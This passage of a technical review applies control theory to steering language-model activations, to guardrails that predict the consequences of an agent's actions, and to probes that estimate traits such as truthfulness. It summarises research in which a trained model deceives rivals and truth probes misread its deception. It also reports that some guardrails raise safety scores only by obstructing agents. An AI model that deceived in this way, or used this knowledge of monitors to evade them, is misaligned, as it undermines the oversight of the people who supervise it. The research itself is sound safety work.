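LiSeCo thus works like a safety filter with a correction rule. It uses feedback, since the size of each change depends on the observed activation, but it does not plan ahead. Skifstad and colleagues object that it treats each layer separately and reacts only to the current activation, which can lead to large changes that degrade the text. They did not test LiSeCo in their own experiments, so the objection rests on LiSeCo's design and on earlier studies. LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the probe's reading, so the text improves only as far as the probe captures the trait.

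### PID steering

The most common form of activation steering adds the same vector whatever the text is. The vector comes from the difference $r(k)$, at each layer $k$, between the average activations for a target set and a contrasting set of prompts. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* interprets this difference as a control error, and adding a multiple of it as proportional control. The rule $u = -0.7x$ left an offset of 0.2 under a constant push, and proportional steering has the same weakness. PID steering therefore adds the two other terms of a PID controller:

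$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\,\big[r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big] + K_d\,\big[r(k) - r(k-1)\big].$$

The sum adds up the differences from earlier layers, and the last term depends on the change since the previous layer. In the sequential version, the engineer computes each $r(k)$ with steering already on in the earlier layers, so that later vectors account for the effect of earlier ones.

The stability proof follows the average error $\bar e$ through the layers,

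$$\bar e(k+1) = \bar A(k)\,\big(\bar e(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k).$$

Here $\bar A(k)$ is the average Jacobian of layer $k$, the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its activation. The disturbance $w(k)$ collects the differences between prompts. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which $\bar A$ can amplify an error, and $q$ the largest such factor under proportional control. The loop with integral gain $h$ is input-to-state stable if $q + Mh < 1$. For example, if $M$ is 1.2 and $K_p$ is 0.5, then $q$ is 0.6 and $h$ must be below 1/3. The integral term then cancels only the part of the disturbance that the layers' Jacobians can reach.

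In an untrained network with 150 layers, the error settled at a nonzero value under proportional control. Adding an integral term removed this error after a large overshoot, which a derivative term reduced. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a trained model. But the untrained network is several times deeper than the models in the toxicity tests, so an integral term has much less time to settle in those models.

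### Is PID steering closed-loop?

Skifstad and colleagues argue that PID steering, introduced as a closed-loop design, is effectively open-loop because it computes its control signals offline. The definition of $r(k)$ as a difference between averages over training prompts supports them, since the engineer can compute every $u(k)$ before the model receives its first real prompt. In the versions that simply add $u(k)$, the added vector is the same whatever the activations are.

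Suppose the average training prompt gives a reading 4 below the target, and the steering vectors add 4 to every reading. A new prompt that starts 1 below the target then ends up 3 above it, while one that starts 10 below is still 6 below. A feedback controller would measure the reading and aim to add 1 for the first prompt and 10 for the second.

The sequential version has a loop, but it runs during design, on the averages, so the theorem about removing the offset applies to the average error. PID steering can also supply the direction for directional ablation, which removes the current activation's component along a fixed direction. The size of the change then depends on the activation, but the direction still comes from the same offline calculation.

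In its inventors' experiments, PID steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. The sequential proportional method it extends lowered the share to 0.68% and 1.21%, respectively. The standard deviations across runs were between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, so PID steering's advantage over that method is not large.

Skifstad and colleagues did not find that advantage when they ran both methods. On Gemma-2-2B, 0.50% of continuations were toxic with the proportional method and 0.86% with PID steering. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the rates were 3.64% and 3.52%, both higher than the unsteered model's 3.26%. They were testing competitors of their own method, and such results depend heavily on tuning, but the benefit of the extra terms is not yet well established.

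### Activation-LQR: direction and setpoint

Skifstad and colleagues measure the current activation at every layer and use a model of the layers to decide how strongly to correct it. Their method, Activation-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator. It starts from the difference between average activations described earlier. For toxicity, the two sets consist of prompts that a public dataset rates as nearly harmless and as highly toxic. At layer $k$ the difference is $e_k = z_{k,+} - z_{k,-}$, where the plus sign marks the harmless prompts. Its length is $\mu_k$, and the feature direction is the unit vector $v_k = e_k/\mu_k$. The reading of an activation, which they call its feature strength, is

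$$\beta_k = v_k^\top z_k.$$

The setpoint for this reading is $\beta_k^* = \lambda \mu_k$, where the user chooses a single number $\lambda$ for all layers. The factor $\mu_k$ is needed because activations differ greatly in size between layers. The controller targets the activation closest to the current one that has the desired reading, which is $z_k + (\beta_k^* - \beta_k)v_k$.

The setpoint is $\lambda\mu_k$, a multiple of the difference between the average harmless and toxic readings, so it need not match the reading of a typical harmless prompt. Suppose the average reading at some layer is 7 for harmless prompts and 3 for toxic ones. Then $\mu_k$ is 4, and $\lambda = 1$ gives a setpoint of 4, close to the toxic average. Setting $\lambda = 1.75$ gives the harmless average. The user therefore has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial.

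The same $\lambda$ can also affect some traits more than others. In one experiment, Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and the church at once. At $\lambda = 0.5$, 14% of the stories involved football and 2% involved the church. At $\lambda = 2.5$, 90% involved football and 62% involved the church.

### Activation-LQR: gains from a model of the layers

The controller's model is a linear approximation of each layer around the average activation for harmless prompts. Its matrix $A_k$ is the layer's Jacobian at $z_{k,+}$. The supervisor can add any vector to the activation, so the model for small deviations is

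$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + \delta u_k.$$

As in the LQR described earlier, a quadratic cost penalises deviations through matrices $Q_k$ and interventions through matrices $R_k$. Starting at the last layer and working backwards, the Riccati recursion gives

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k,$$

$$S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top\big[S_{k+1} - S_{k+1}(S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}\big]A_k,$$

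where $S_{k+1}$ expresses how costly a deviation after layer $k$ will be in the remaining layers. The steering law is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

If interventions were not penalized, $K_k$ would equal $A_k$, and the controller would add approximately what the layer itself would have added if its incoming activation had been on target. With a penalty, it adds less, by an amount that depends on the later layers. For example, suppose the state is a single number, $Q$ and $R$ are 1, and one more layer follows. The controller makes 85% of the full correction now if that layer triples a deviation, but only 53% if it halves one. LiSeCo would make the same correction in both cases because it does not take later layers into account.

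Activation-LQR is closed-loop because it computes $v_k^\top z_k$ from the current activation. But this is the only number the controller uses from each layer's activation, which has thousands of entries, and it changes only the multiplier of $K_k v_k$, a vector fixed in advance.

The engineer computes all gains once, for the layers of one forward pass. The plan ends with the current token, and the controller applies the same gains in the next forward pass, regardless of how the text has changed. This is not receding-horizon control, because the controller never solves a new planning problem. The method also sets no hard limits on the activation or the input.

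Reusing the gains makes sense only if the Jacobians are similar across texts. To test this on Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer, using a score that is 1 if the strongest output directions coincide. For arbitrary prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers. For related prompts, it varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

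A score of 0.5 is a substantial mismatch, and even a high score does not rule one out, because the formula compares only the directions in which the layers' outputs change, not the input changes that cause them. Two layers could score 1 even if entirely different changes in the activation moved their outputs in the same direction. This matters because the controller depends on how each layer passes on a change along $v_k$.

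### The tracking bound

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound on how far the activation can stray from the path of average activations. For a controller that applies $\delta u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$, let $d_k$ be the size of the deviation $\delta z_k$, and let $g_{k,i}$ be the largest factor by which the matrices $A_j - K_j$ from layer $i$ to layer $k-1$ can together amplify a deviation. Then

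$$d_k \le g_{k,1}\,d_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} g_{k,i+1}\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{1}{2}L_i\,d_i^2\Big).$$

The first term comes from the initial deviation. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ arises because a nonlinear layer does not map one average activation to the next, so the averages do not form a path that the network would follow. The last part bounds the linearisation error, which grows with the square of the deviation, and $L_i$ describes how strongly the layer curves.

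Suppose each matrix halves the deviation, the residual is 0.1 and $L$ is 1. The bound for the next layer is then half the current deviation, plus half its square, plus 0.1. If the deviation starts below about 0.72, the bound approaches about 0.28. If it starts above 0.72, the bound grows at every layer and soon becomes too large to be useful. The network may still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

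In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. Each $L_i$ was the largest value observed in sampled runs, so the bound is a worst case only for prompts like the sampled ones.

The theorem also covers a different controller from the one used for steering. Its controller, like the one in the test runs, corrects the whole deviation from the nominal path. The steering law corrects only the reading along $v_k$, so its matrix is $A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top$ instead of $A_k - K_k$, and it provides no feedback for deviations orthogonal to $v_k$. A corollary bounds the error in the reading, but it uses the theorem's matrices and assumes that the nominal path already has the desired readings. When the nominal path consists of average activations, this assumption holds only if the setpoint matches their readings.

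### How well Activation-LQR works

To measure toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts in each of five rounds, let it write up to 100 tokens per prompt, and counted the continuations that a classifier marked as toxic. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a second language model predicts the text poorly. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

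The truthfulness experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of answers that judge models rate as truthful times the percentage they rate as informative. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, tests whether steering damages other abilities. The table gives values before and after steering, and its MMLU results come from the truthfulness experiments.

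| Model | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity | Truthfulness score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.64 → 67.81 | 51.94 → 48.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 → 0.12 | 8.96 → 22.35 | 41.60 → 60.60 | 67.84 → 65.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.22 → 63.63 | 64.71 → 65.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.17 → 76.28 | 78.80 → 71.66 |
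| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.29 → 84.70 | 82.83 → 75.40 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from about 4.2% to 0.2%, while perplexity rose by 37%. The proportional method left 0.5% of continuations toxic but kept perplexity at 8.70, so an operator might reasonably prefer either result. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity rose to two and a half times its original value. The larger models lost much less fluency. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B, still produced 1.12% toxic continuations, down from 5.64%.

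The effect also appeared on a second dataset of toxic comments, although the feature direction came from the first. On the second dataset, toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B fell from 7.18% to 0.24%.

The truthfulness gains are large but may be smaller on new questions. Skifstad and colleagues took the feature direction from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested on the open-ended version, which contains the same questions, and they do not report holding any out for the test. The competing methods used the same data, so the comparison with them is fair.

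Qwen-2.5-14B answered misleading questions more truthfully, but its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by about seven percentage points. This drop also suggests that the direction represents more than truth.

Skifstad and colleagues built a PID controller that uses the same online reading and setpoint as Activation-LQR but no Jacobians, so comparing the two indicates how much the model of the layers contributes. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the PID controller reached a truthfulness score of 61.48, well below Activation-LQR's 76.28.

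The toxicity results are mixed. A separate test used highly toxic prompts and several values of $\lambda$, and measured repetition by the share of adjacent word pairs that were unique. On Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR did better. At its strongest setting, 1.3% of continuations were toxic and 55% of word pairs were unique, compared with 2.7% and 54% for the PID controller. On Gemma-2-9B the PID controller did better, with 1.0% toxic continuations and 63% unique pairs, compared with 1.5% and 56% for Activation-LQR. Across the models, the PID controller tended to produce incoherent text at high settings, while Activation-LQR's text usually stayed readable.

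Steering moderately increases computing time and memory use. On one graphics card, it slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the gain matrices added 2 gigabytes to the model's 9.6. Much of this overhead seems avoidable for a single fixed trait, because an engineer could store the vector $K_k v_k$ instead of the whole matrix.

### Barrier methods for text

A control barrier function limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Miyaoka and Inoue's *CBF-LLM* (2024) applies this limit at each token. Suppose a classifier gives the text so far a margin of 0.5, and the margin may fall by at most a fifth of its current value per token. The filter removes every candidate token that would bring the margin below 0.4, and the model samples from the rest. The filter needs at least one acceptable candidate at each step, but a text that satisfies the limit now may have none later, as with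 the one-number plant between 5 and 6.

Other barrier methods treat a transformer's depth as time. *Stopping LLMs from going rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) models this time as continuous. Its filter changes the first token's vector, but the classifier uses the last token's vector. Attention has to carry the change from one to the other, so the control input doesn't directly set the margin's rate of change but affects how that rate changes, much as pressing a car's accelerator changes its speed before its position.

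Such a filter keeps the margin $h$ from becoming negative but allows it to come arbitrarily close to zero. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance $\varepsilon$. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which becomes infinite as the margin falls to the clearance. One choice is

$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon},$$

and the filter enforces

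$$\dot V \le -\beta\,\big(V(h) - V(h_c)\big),$$

where $h_c$ is a larger clearance that it tries to restore, and $\beta$ sets how fast. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, a margin of 0.2 must grow at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time. A margin of 0.4 may shrink at up to 0.28. The condition on the input is linear, so the smallest sufficient change has a simple formula.

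Singh and colleagues prove that the margin never falls below its starting value or $h_c$, whichever is smaller. The proof assumes a smooth classifier, an input of unlimited size that the filter updates continuously, and a starting margin that is not already shrinking too fast. The input must also be able to influence the margin throughout the region where the transformer operates. As this influence approaches zero, the required input can grow without limit.

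The simulation of the filter used a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, in which each token is a point on a circle. The toxicity score depends only on the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. In 150 trials, the margin never became negative with either the new filter or the earlier one. The median closest approach was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the earlier one.

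The new filter still went below the clearance of 0.1 in two trials (1.3%), although the continuous-time theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the gaps between updates are the cause but have not confirmed this. The new filter's average input was also about 56 times larger, at 24.2 compared with 0.43.

Under a small adversarial disturbance of the input, the margin became negative in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the earlier one. Doubling the disturbance raised these rates to 65% and 78%.

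Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. Their equations leave out individual layers and random token sampling, so the simulation produced no text.

Skifstad and colleagues included a related method, ODESteer, in their comparison on real language models. They class it as a barrier method. On Qwen-2.5-14B, ODESteer raised the truthfulness score to 71.56, less than Activation-LQR did, but left MMLU almost unchanged at 78.08. On Llama-3-8B, it reached about the same truthfulness as Activation-LQR, but MMLU fell by five points.

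### Steering models that control robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) adapt the projection method to these models. They fit a linear observer that predicts a feature, such as how far the robot will move, from the average activation over all tokens. If the prediction lies outside a chosen interval, the controller adds the same vector to every token's activation, just large enough to bring the prediction to the nearest end of the interval. They prove that spreading the change evenly over the tokens minimizes the total intervention needed to shift the average by a given amount.

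Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the controller on the model π0.5, in simulation and on a real robot. With the controller, the robot satisfied the chosen constraints more often and still performed its tasks, using about 1% more computation. In these tests, each movement changes the next camera image, so the controller also gets feedback from the physical world.

Instruments can measure a robot's movement far more directly than a judge model can check whether an answer is true. But the controller guarantees only that the observer's prediction lies in the interval, so Buurmeijer and colleagues also report how often the actual behaviour does. They note that timing matters too, because steering cannot undo a choice the robot has already made, such as a grasp.

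## Can a supervisor correct an AI agent by predicting the consequences of its actions?

Steering cannot undo what a robot has already done, so a supervisor may prefer to check each action before the agent takes it. The safety filters described earlier do this for learned controllers. For an AI agent, the language model is the controller, and the plant is whatever the model acts on, such as a car, a bank account or a file system. Guardrails for chatbots mostly classify text as acceptable or not. As *DreamGuard* (2026) points out, an agent's outputs become actions, so its guardrail has to evaluate those actions.

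### Why one output is not enough

Suppose a language model steers a car that travels at 10 metres per second and cannot brake. The model chooses left, right or straight every half second, which is every 5 metres, and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. The car is heading for the middle of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. To clear the obstacle, the car must begin its tightest turn at least 8.4 metres from the edge.

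When the car is 9 metres from the obstacle, the agent proposes to go straight. Half a second later, the car would be 4 metres away, too close for any steering to prevent a collision. A check of only the next step would miss this danger because the car wouldn't have hit the obstacle yet. Checking the output alone would miss it too, because "steer straight" is harmless on an empty road. If the supervisor blocks the output and the agent does nothing, the car still goes straight.

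Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) simulate such a car in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They argue that safety depends on the whole sequence of actions and their effects, and that a guardrail must supply a safe action when it rejects an unsafe one.

### The best achievable worst margin

Their guardrail starts from a failure margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the state of the world $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For the car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The guardrail cannot observe $s$ directly, so it uses a latent state $z$, which encodes the agent's recent observations and actions and serves as an observer's estimate.

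The safety value function is the best achievable worst margin:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

Each policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, leads to some smallest margin over time, and $V$ is the largest of these. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does. For a proposed action $a$, the corresponding value is

$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(s_+),\; \mathbb{E}[V(z_+)]\},$$

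where the plus sign marks the next step and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The guardrail passes the action if $Q$ is positive and otherwise applies the action with the highest $Q$. The same function therefore provides both the monitor and the fallback policy.

The average can hide a danger when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to a value of 100 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth. The average is 85, so the action can pass even though failure is unavoidable afterwards in one case out of ten.

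### A purchase that is affordable today

An agent shops with an account that holds $1,000. The balance must never fall below $300, and a compulsory rent payment of $600 is due at the end of the month. If the agent buys nothing, the lowest balance will be $400, so $V$ is 100.

The agent first proposes to spend $80. This would leave $320 after the rent, so $Q$ is 20 and the guardrail allows the purchase. The agent then proposes to spend another $60. This would leave $860 for now, far above the minimum, but only $260 after the rent, so $Q$ is −40 and the guardrail replaces the purchase with buying nothing.

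The value also depends on which corrections remain possible. If the shop refunds the first item before the rent is due, the agent can spend the $60, recover the $80 and end with $340. $Q$ is then 40, and the second purchase passes.

A wrong prediction can make the guardrail act too late. If the rent has risen to $630 but the guardrail's model does not include the increase, the first purchase already leads to a final balance of $290. The guardrail also acts too late if the rent never appears in the agent's observations, because the latent state then contains no information about it.

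### Learning the value function

Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a simulator to approximate the value function. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with about a billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. They train its score for each possible answer to approximate $Q$. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card.

To make the training method work, they discount the future:

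$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_+) + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(s_+),\; \max_{a_+} Q(z_+,a_+)\}.$$

The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives the present margin some weight even when a later failure is certain. In the bank example, suppose the present margin is $595, the second purchase costs $25 and the rent is due one step later. The final balance is $295, which is $5 too low, but the discounted value is 0.01 × 595 − 0.99 × 5 = 1, so the guardrail allows the purchase. If the rent is due 30 steps later, it allows even a shortfall of $150. In the driving tasks, where the equation also includes a goal to reach, discounting makes the guardrail more cautious.

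### Driving

In one test, each guardrail drove the car by itself. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a guardrail that receives the true state and approximates the ideal filter. They also tested general language models prompted to act as guardrails, and fallback policies trained on ratings of single answers. The ratings came either from a language model's judgement or from comparing each answer with the true-state guardrail's choice.

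| Guardrail | Reached goal safely (%) | Failed (%) | Recoverable actions accepted (%) | Unrecoverable actions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 85.2 | 13.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Single answers, true-state choice | 81.9 | 16.2 | – | – |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 | 99 | 56 |
| Single answers, model's judgement | 44.4 | 55.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 | 2 | 92 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3 | 72.5 | 52 | 58 |

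An action counts as recoverable here if the guardrail's own fallback could still avoid failure afterwards. ReGuard accepted 44% of the unrecoverable actions. It predicted almost perfectly which states a very good driver could avoid failure from, but it overestimated how well its own fallback could drive. GPT-5 rejected 92% of the unrecoverable actions, but only because it rejected nearly every action. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so its poor result may not apply to them.

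In another test, the guardrails supervised three small language models that drove the car. The same ReGuard, without retraining, gave the highest success rate with all three. A conventional monitor, which predicted only whether the next step would end in failure and stopped the simulation if so, had the lowest failure rate. But a real car cannot stop instantly, and the monitor's success rate was no higher than without a guardrail.

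Giving this monitor a fallback policy barely helped, even when the fallback was the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs by itself. The monitor raised the alarm too late for any policy to recover, like an alarm at 4 metres in the earlier example. This is good evidence for training the monitor and the fallback together.

The success rates are weaker evidence of whether ReGuard preserves the agent's own performance. ReGuard was also trained to reach the goal, so whenever it intervenes, it also works toward that goal.

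### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping task, a cart holds up to ten items, and the agent can remove at most five to bring the total under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while three smaller Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few for a firm conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%.

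In the third domain, the guardrail could only advise the driver, which was another language model. When ReGuard advised only if the driver's intended action seemed unsafe, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% and safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. It intervened in 62% of steps. With a different driver, instructed to do the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so these runs test only whether it can persuade the driver.

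### What remains of the guarantee

Pandya and colleagues do not claim that ReGuard has the ideal filter's guarantee, because its value function and fallback are both learned. If the estimated value could be up to 30 too high, for example, the guardrail would have to reject every action with an estimate below 30, but training does not establish how large the error can be. Pandya and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to obtain guarantees after training, though these would hold only under the calibration conditions.

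The simulator is also a model of the world. The simulated car moves past two fixed obstacles without random disturbances, and the text gives its position, its heading and the relevant distances. Pandya and colleagues trained and tested ReGuard in simulation, so the results do not show how it performs when the simulator differs from the real world. They acknowledge that many kinds of agent still lack reliable simulators. For an agent that sends emails or changes shared software, a simulator would have to reproduce how other people and programs respond.

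### Predictions by a language model

Other guardrails predict an action's consequences with a language model instead of such a simulator. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate computers and attributes its failures to the limits of the model's reasoning and of the safety rules it receives.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, using four language models. When the guardrail could block actions in digital office tasks, safety scores rose for all four models, by 2.7 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell by up to 8.4 points, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. When the agent could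 ignore the predictions, changes in the office-task safety scores ranged from −3.4 to +2.6 points.

The predictors were less reliable when predicting further ahead. Several missed many more of the risky actions after the first step, but their overall accuracy hardly changed because most actions were harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions for one model with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. With inverted predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 but task completion dropped to 13.7. A high safety score may therefore mean only that the guardrail obstructs the agent. In another test, the guardrail ran each action in an isolated copy of the environment to obtain its actual immediate result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, so exact information about the next step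 was not enough to prevent later violations.

### When stopping is a safe fallback

A physical agent usually needs time and space to stop. A real car could brake, but if it were travelling at 10 metres per second and slowed by 5 metres per second every second, it would need 10 metres to stop. In the earlier example, it would therefore have to start braking even sooner than it would have to start steering.

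Software can often stop between two actions without harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) explicitly assumes that the agent can halt and hand over to a person in every state that is not already unsafe. OpenAI's fallback in September 2026 was also to stop. It paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with stronger defences, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

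Stopping does not always prevent harm, even for software agents. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping task, a cart may already be over budget, and an agent that refuses to act leaves it over budget at checkout. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable.

Where halting is safe, it makes a guarantee much easier to obtain. Baheri and Wei describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. From logs, they estimate how often each type of action leads to each new situation. They then bound the probability of irreversible harm within $k$ steps:

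$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\;\max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

$D(s)$ contains the actions that the filter permits, and $C_{s,a}$ contains all transition probabilities consistent with the logs. Pandya and colleagues assume the best possible continuation, because their fallback is supposed to provide it. Baheri and Wei assume the worst permitted one, so their bound holds for any language model behind the filter. The bound holds with a stated confidence if the yes-or-no facts capture everything relevant to what happens next and the engineer has listed every possible result of each action. The engineer can use logs to disprove the first condition, but not to prove it.

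Baheri and Wei's filter blocks a forbidden action and lets the agent propose another, halting only after blocking four actions in a row. A filter that always halts has zero risk, but they call it "safe and useless". In a small file-system test with seven controllers, six of them based on language models, no unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 episodes with the filter. Without it, up to 84.7% of a controller's episodes ended unsafely. The filter also raised one model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a block the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped, which immediate halting would have prevented.

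Other agents recover less often. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on airline and retail tasks. After an intervention, the better model completed 21% of the simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero in the complex retail tasks. Even an agent that completes its task may not have recovered safely, because it may have given up a protection on its new route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) therefore counts tasks completed with the protection intact separately from all completed tasks.

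## Can the supervisor measure what it needs to know about a trained network?

The first of the seven assumptions is that the controller measures the full state. A computer can record every activation of a neural network, but people want limits on truthfulness, intent or risk, which the supervisor has to estimate with a probe or another classifier. This puts the first assumption in doubt. If the supervisor writes its constraints in terms of these estimates, the fourth assumption, that the constraints express what people want, is also in doubt.

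### Reading the state and reading a trait

In control theory, a state is observable if the measurements determine it. For example, the height of Johansson's quadcopter is not observable from velocity readings. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies a closely related concept to language models whose state is the context window, the text the model takes into account. Once the model's output fills the window, anyone who has read that output knows the whole state. With the weights, they can also recompute every activation, but they still may not know whether a sentence in the text is true.

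Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore call a single feature of a robot's behaviour observable at a layer if one function recovers its value from that layer's activations for every input. In practice this never holds exactly, so they report how accurately a linear observer recovers the feature. Across several robot-controlling networks, linear observers explained 81 to 100% of the variance in the position of the robot's hand, but much less of the variance in its next movement. A supervisor needs information about the next movement to prevent an action. Buurmeijer and colleagues caution that recordings from real robots are noisy, so an observer may score low even when the activations contain the information.

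### What a truth probe measures

Activation-LQR estimates a trait by reading activations along the difference between two average activations. This kind of estimate can track something other than the trait. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes for truth fail on simple negations, which suggests that the probes detect features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

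A probe can go wrong in this way even if it makes no mistakes on the data used to check it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward gave the false answer in every test with a rival.

Jayabahu fitted a linear probe for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. The score was the probability that the probe ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.006, ranking almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

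With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training labels cannot determine which of the two the probe detects. With rivals, they are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the answer the model should give. Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the network had erased or hidden the truth, although the second probe could still recover it.

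The controller that always applied $u = -0.7x$ had the same difficulty. Its input was always the same multiple of the state, so its data were not enough to estimate the growth factor and the strength of the input's effect separately. To separate truth from the prescribed answer, the supervisor needs labelled examples in which the network deceives, and these may be hard to obtain for a deployed model.

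Checking the probe on new conversations with allies does not show whether it will work on conversations with rivals. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The game is very simple, with one-token answers and the bit stated in the prompt, so the successful probe may only have read a stored copy of the prompt. That probe was also trained on about twice as many examples as the unsuccessful one.

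### How an observer's error enters the loop

Suppose a supervisor uses such a probe to decide how strongly to steer. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, derives how far the true quantity can end up from its target. Let $h$ be the activation, $z(h)$ the true quantity and $\hat z(h)$ the observer's estimate, and assume that both are weighted sums of the activation's entries plus a constant. The controller repeatedly edits the activation along a fixed direction $d$:

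$$h_{t+1} = h_t + K\,\hat e_t\, d, \qquad \hat e_t = y^* - \hat z(h_t).$$

Here $y^*$ is the target value, $K$ is the gain and $\hat e_t$ is the reported error. The true error is $e_t = y^* - z(h_t)$.

Let one unit of movement along $d$ raise the estimate by $g_E$ and the true quantity by $g_T$. At each step the estimate rises by $K g_E \hat e_t$, so the reported error shrinks by the factor $p = 1 - K g_E$. After $T$ steps it is $\hat e_T = p^T \hat e_0$. Adding up all the edits gives a total movement along $d$ of

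$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} K\,\hat e_t = \frac{1-p^T}{g_E}\,\hat e_0.$$

The true quantity rises by $g_T$ times this amount. Two numbers describe the observer's mistakes. The starting mismatch is $m_0 = z(h_0) - \hat z(h_0)$, and the response mismatch is $\rho = (g_T - g_E)/g_E$. Since $e_0 = \hat e_0 - m_0$ and $g_T/g_E = 1 + \rho$, the true error after $T$ steps is

$$e_T = \hat e_T - m_0 - \rho\,(\hat e_0 - \hat e_T).$$

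Feedback shrinks only the first term, which is the error that the observer still reports.

Take a target of 1, an initial estimate of 0 and a true starting value of 0.2. The reported error is then 1 and the starting mismatch is 0.2. With a gain of 0.35 and an expected response of 0.85, each step multiplies the reported error by 0.7025, and after 15 steps it is about 0.005. If the true quantity responds 10% more strongly than expected, the true error is

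$$e_{15} \approx 0.005 - 0.2 - 0.0995 \approx -0.29.$$

The observer's estimate is almost exactly on target, but the true value is 1.29. After four steps, the true value was only 0.03 above the target, but the estimated error was still 0.24, so the controller kept applying corrections.

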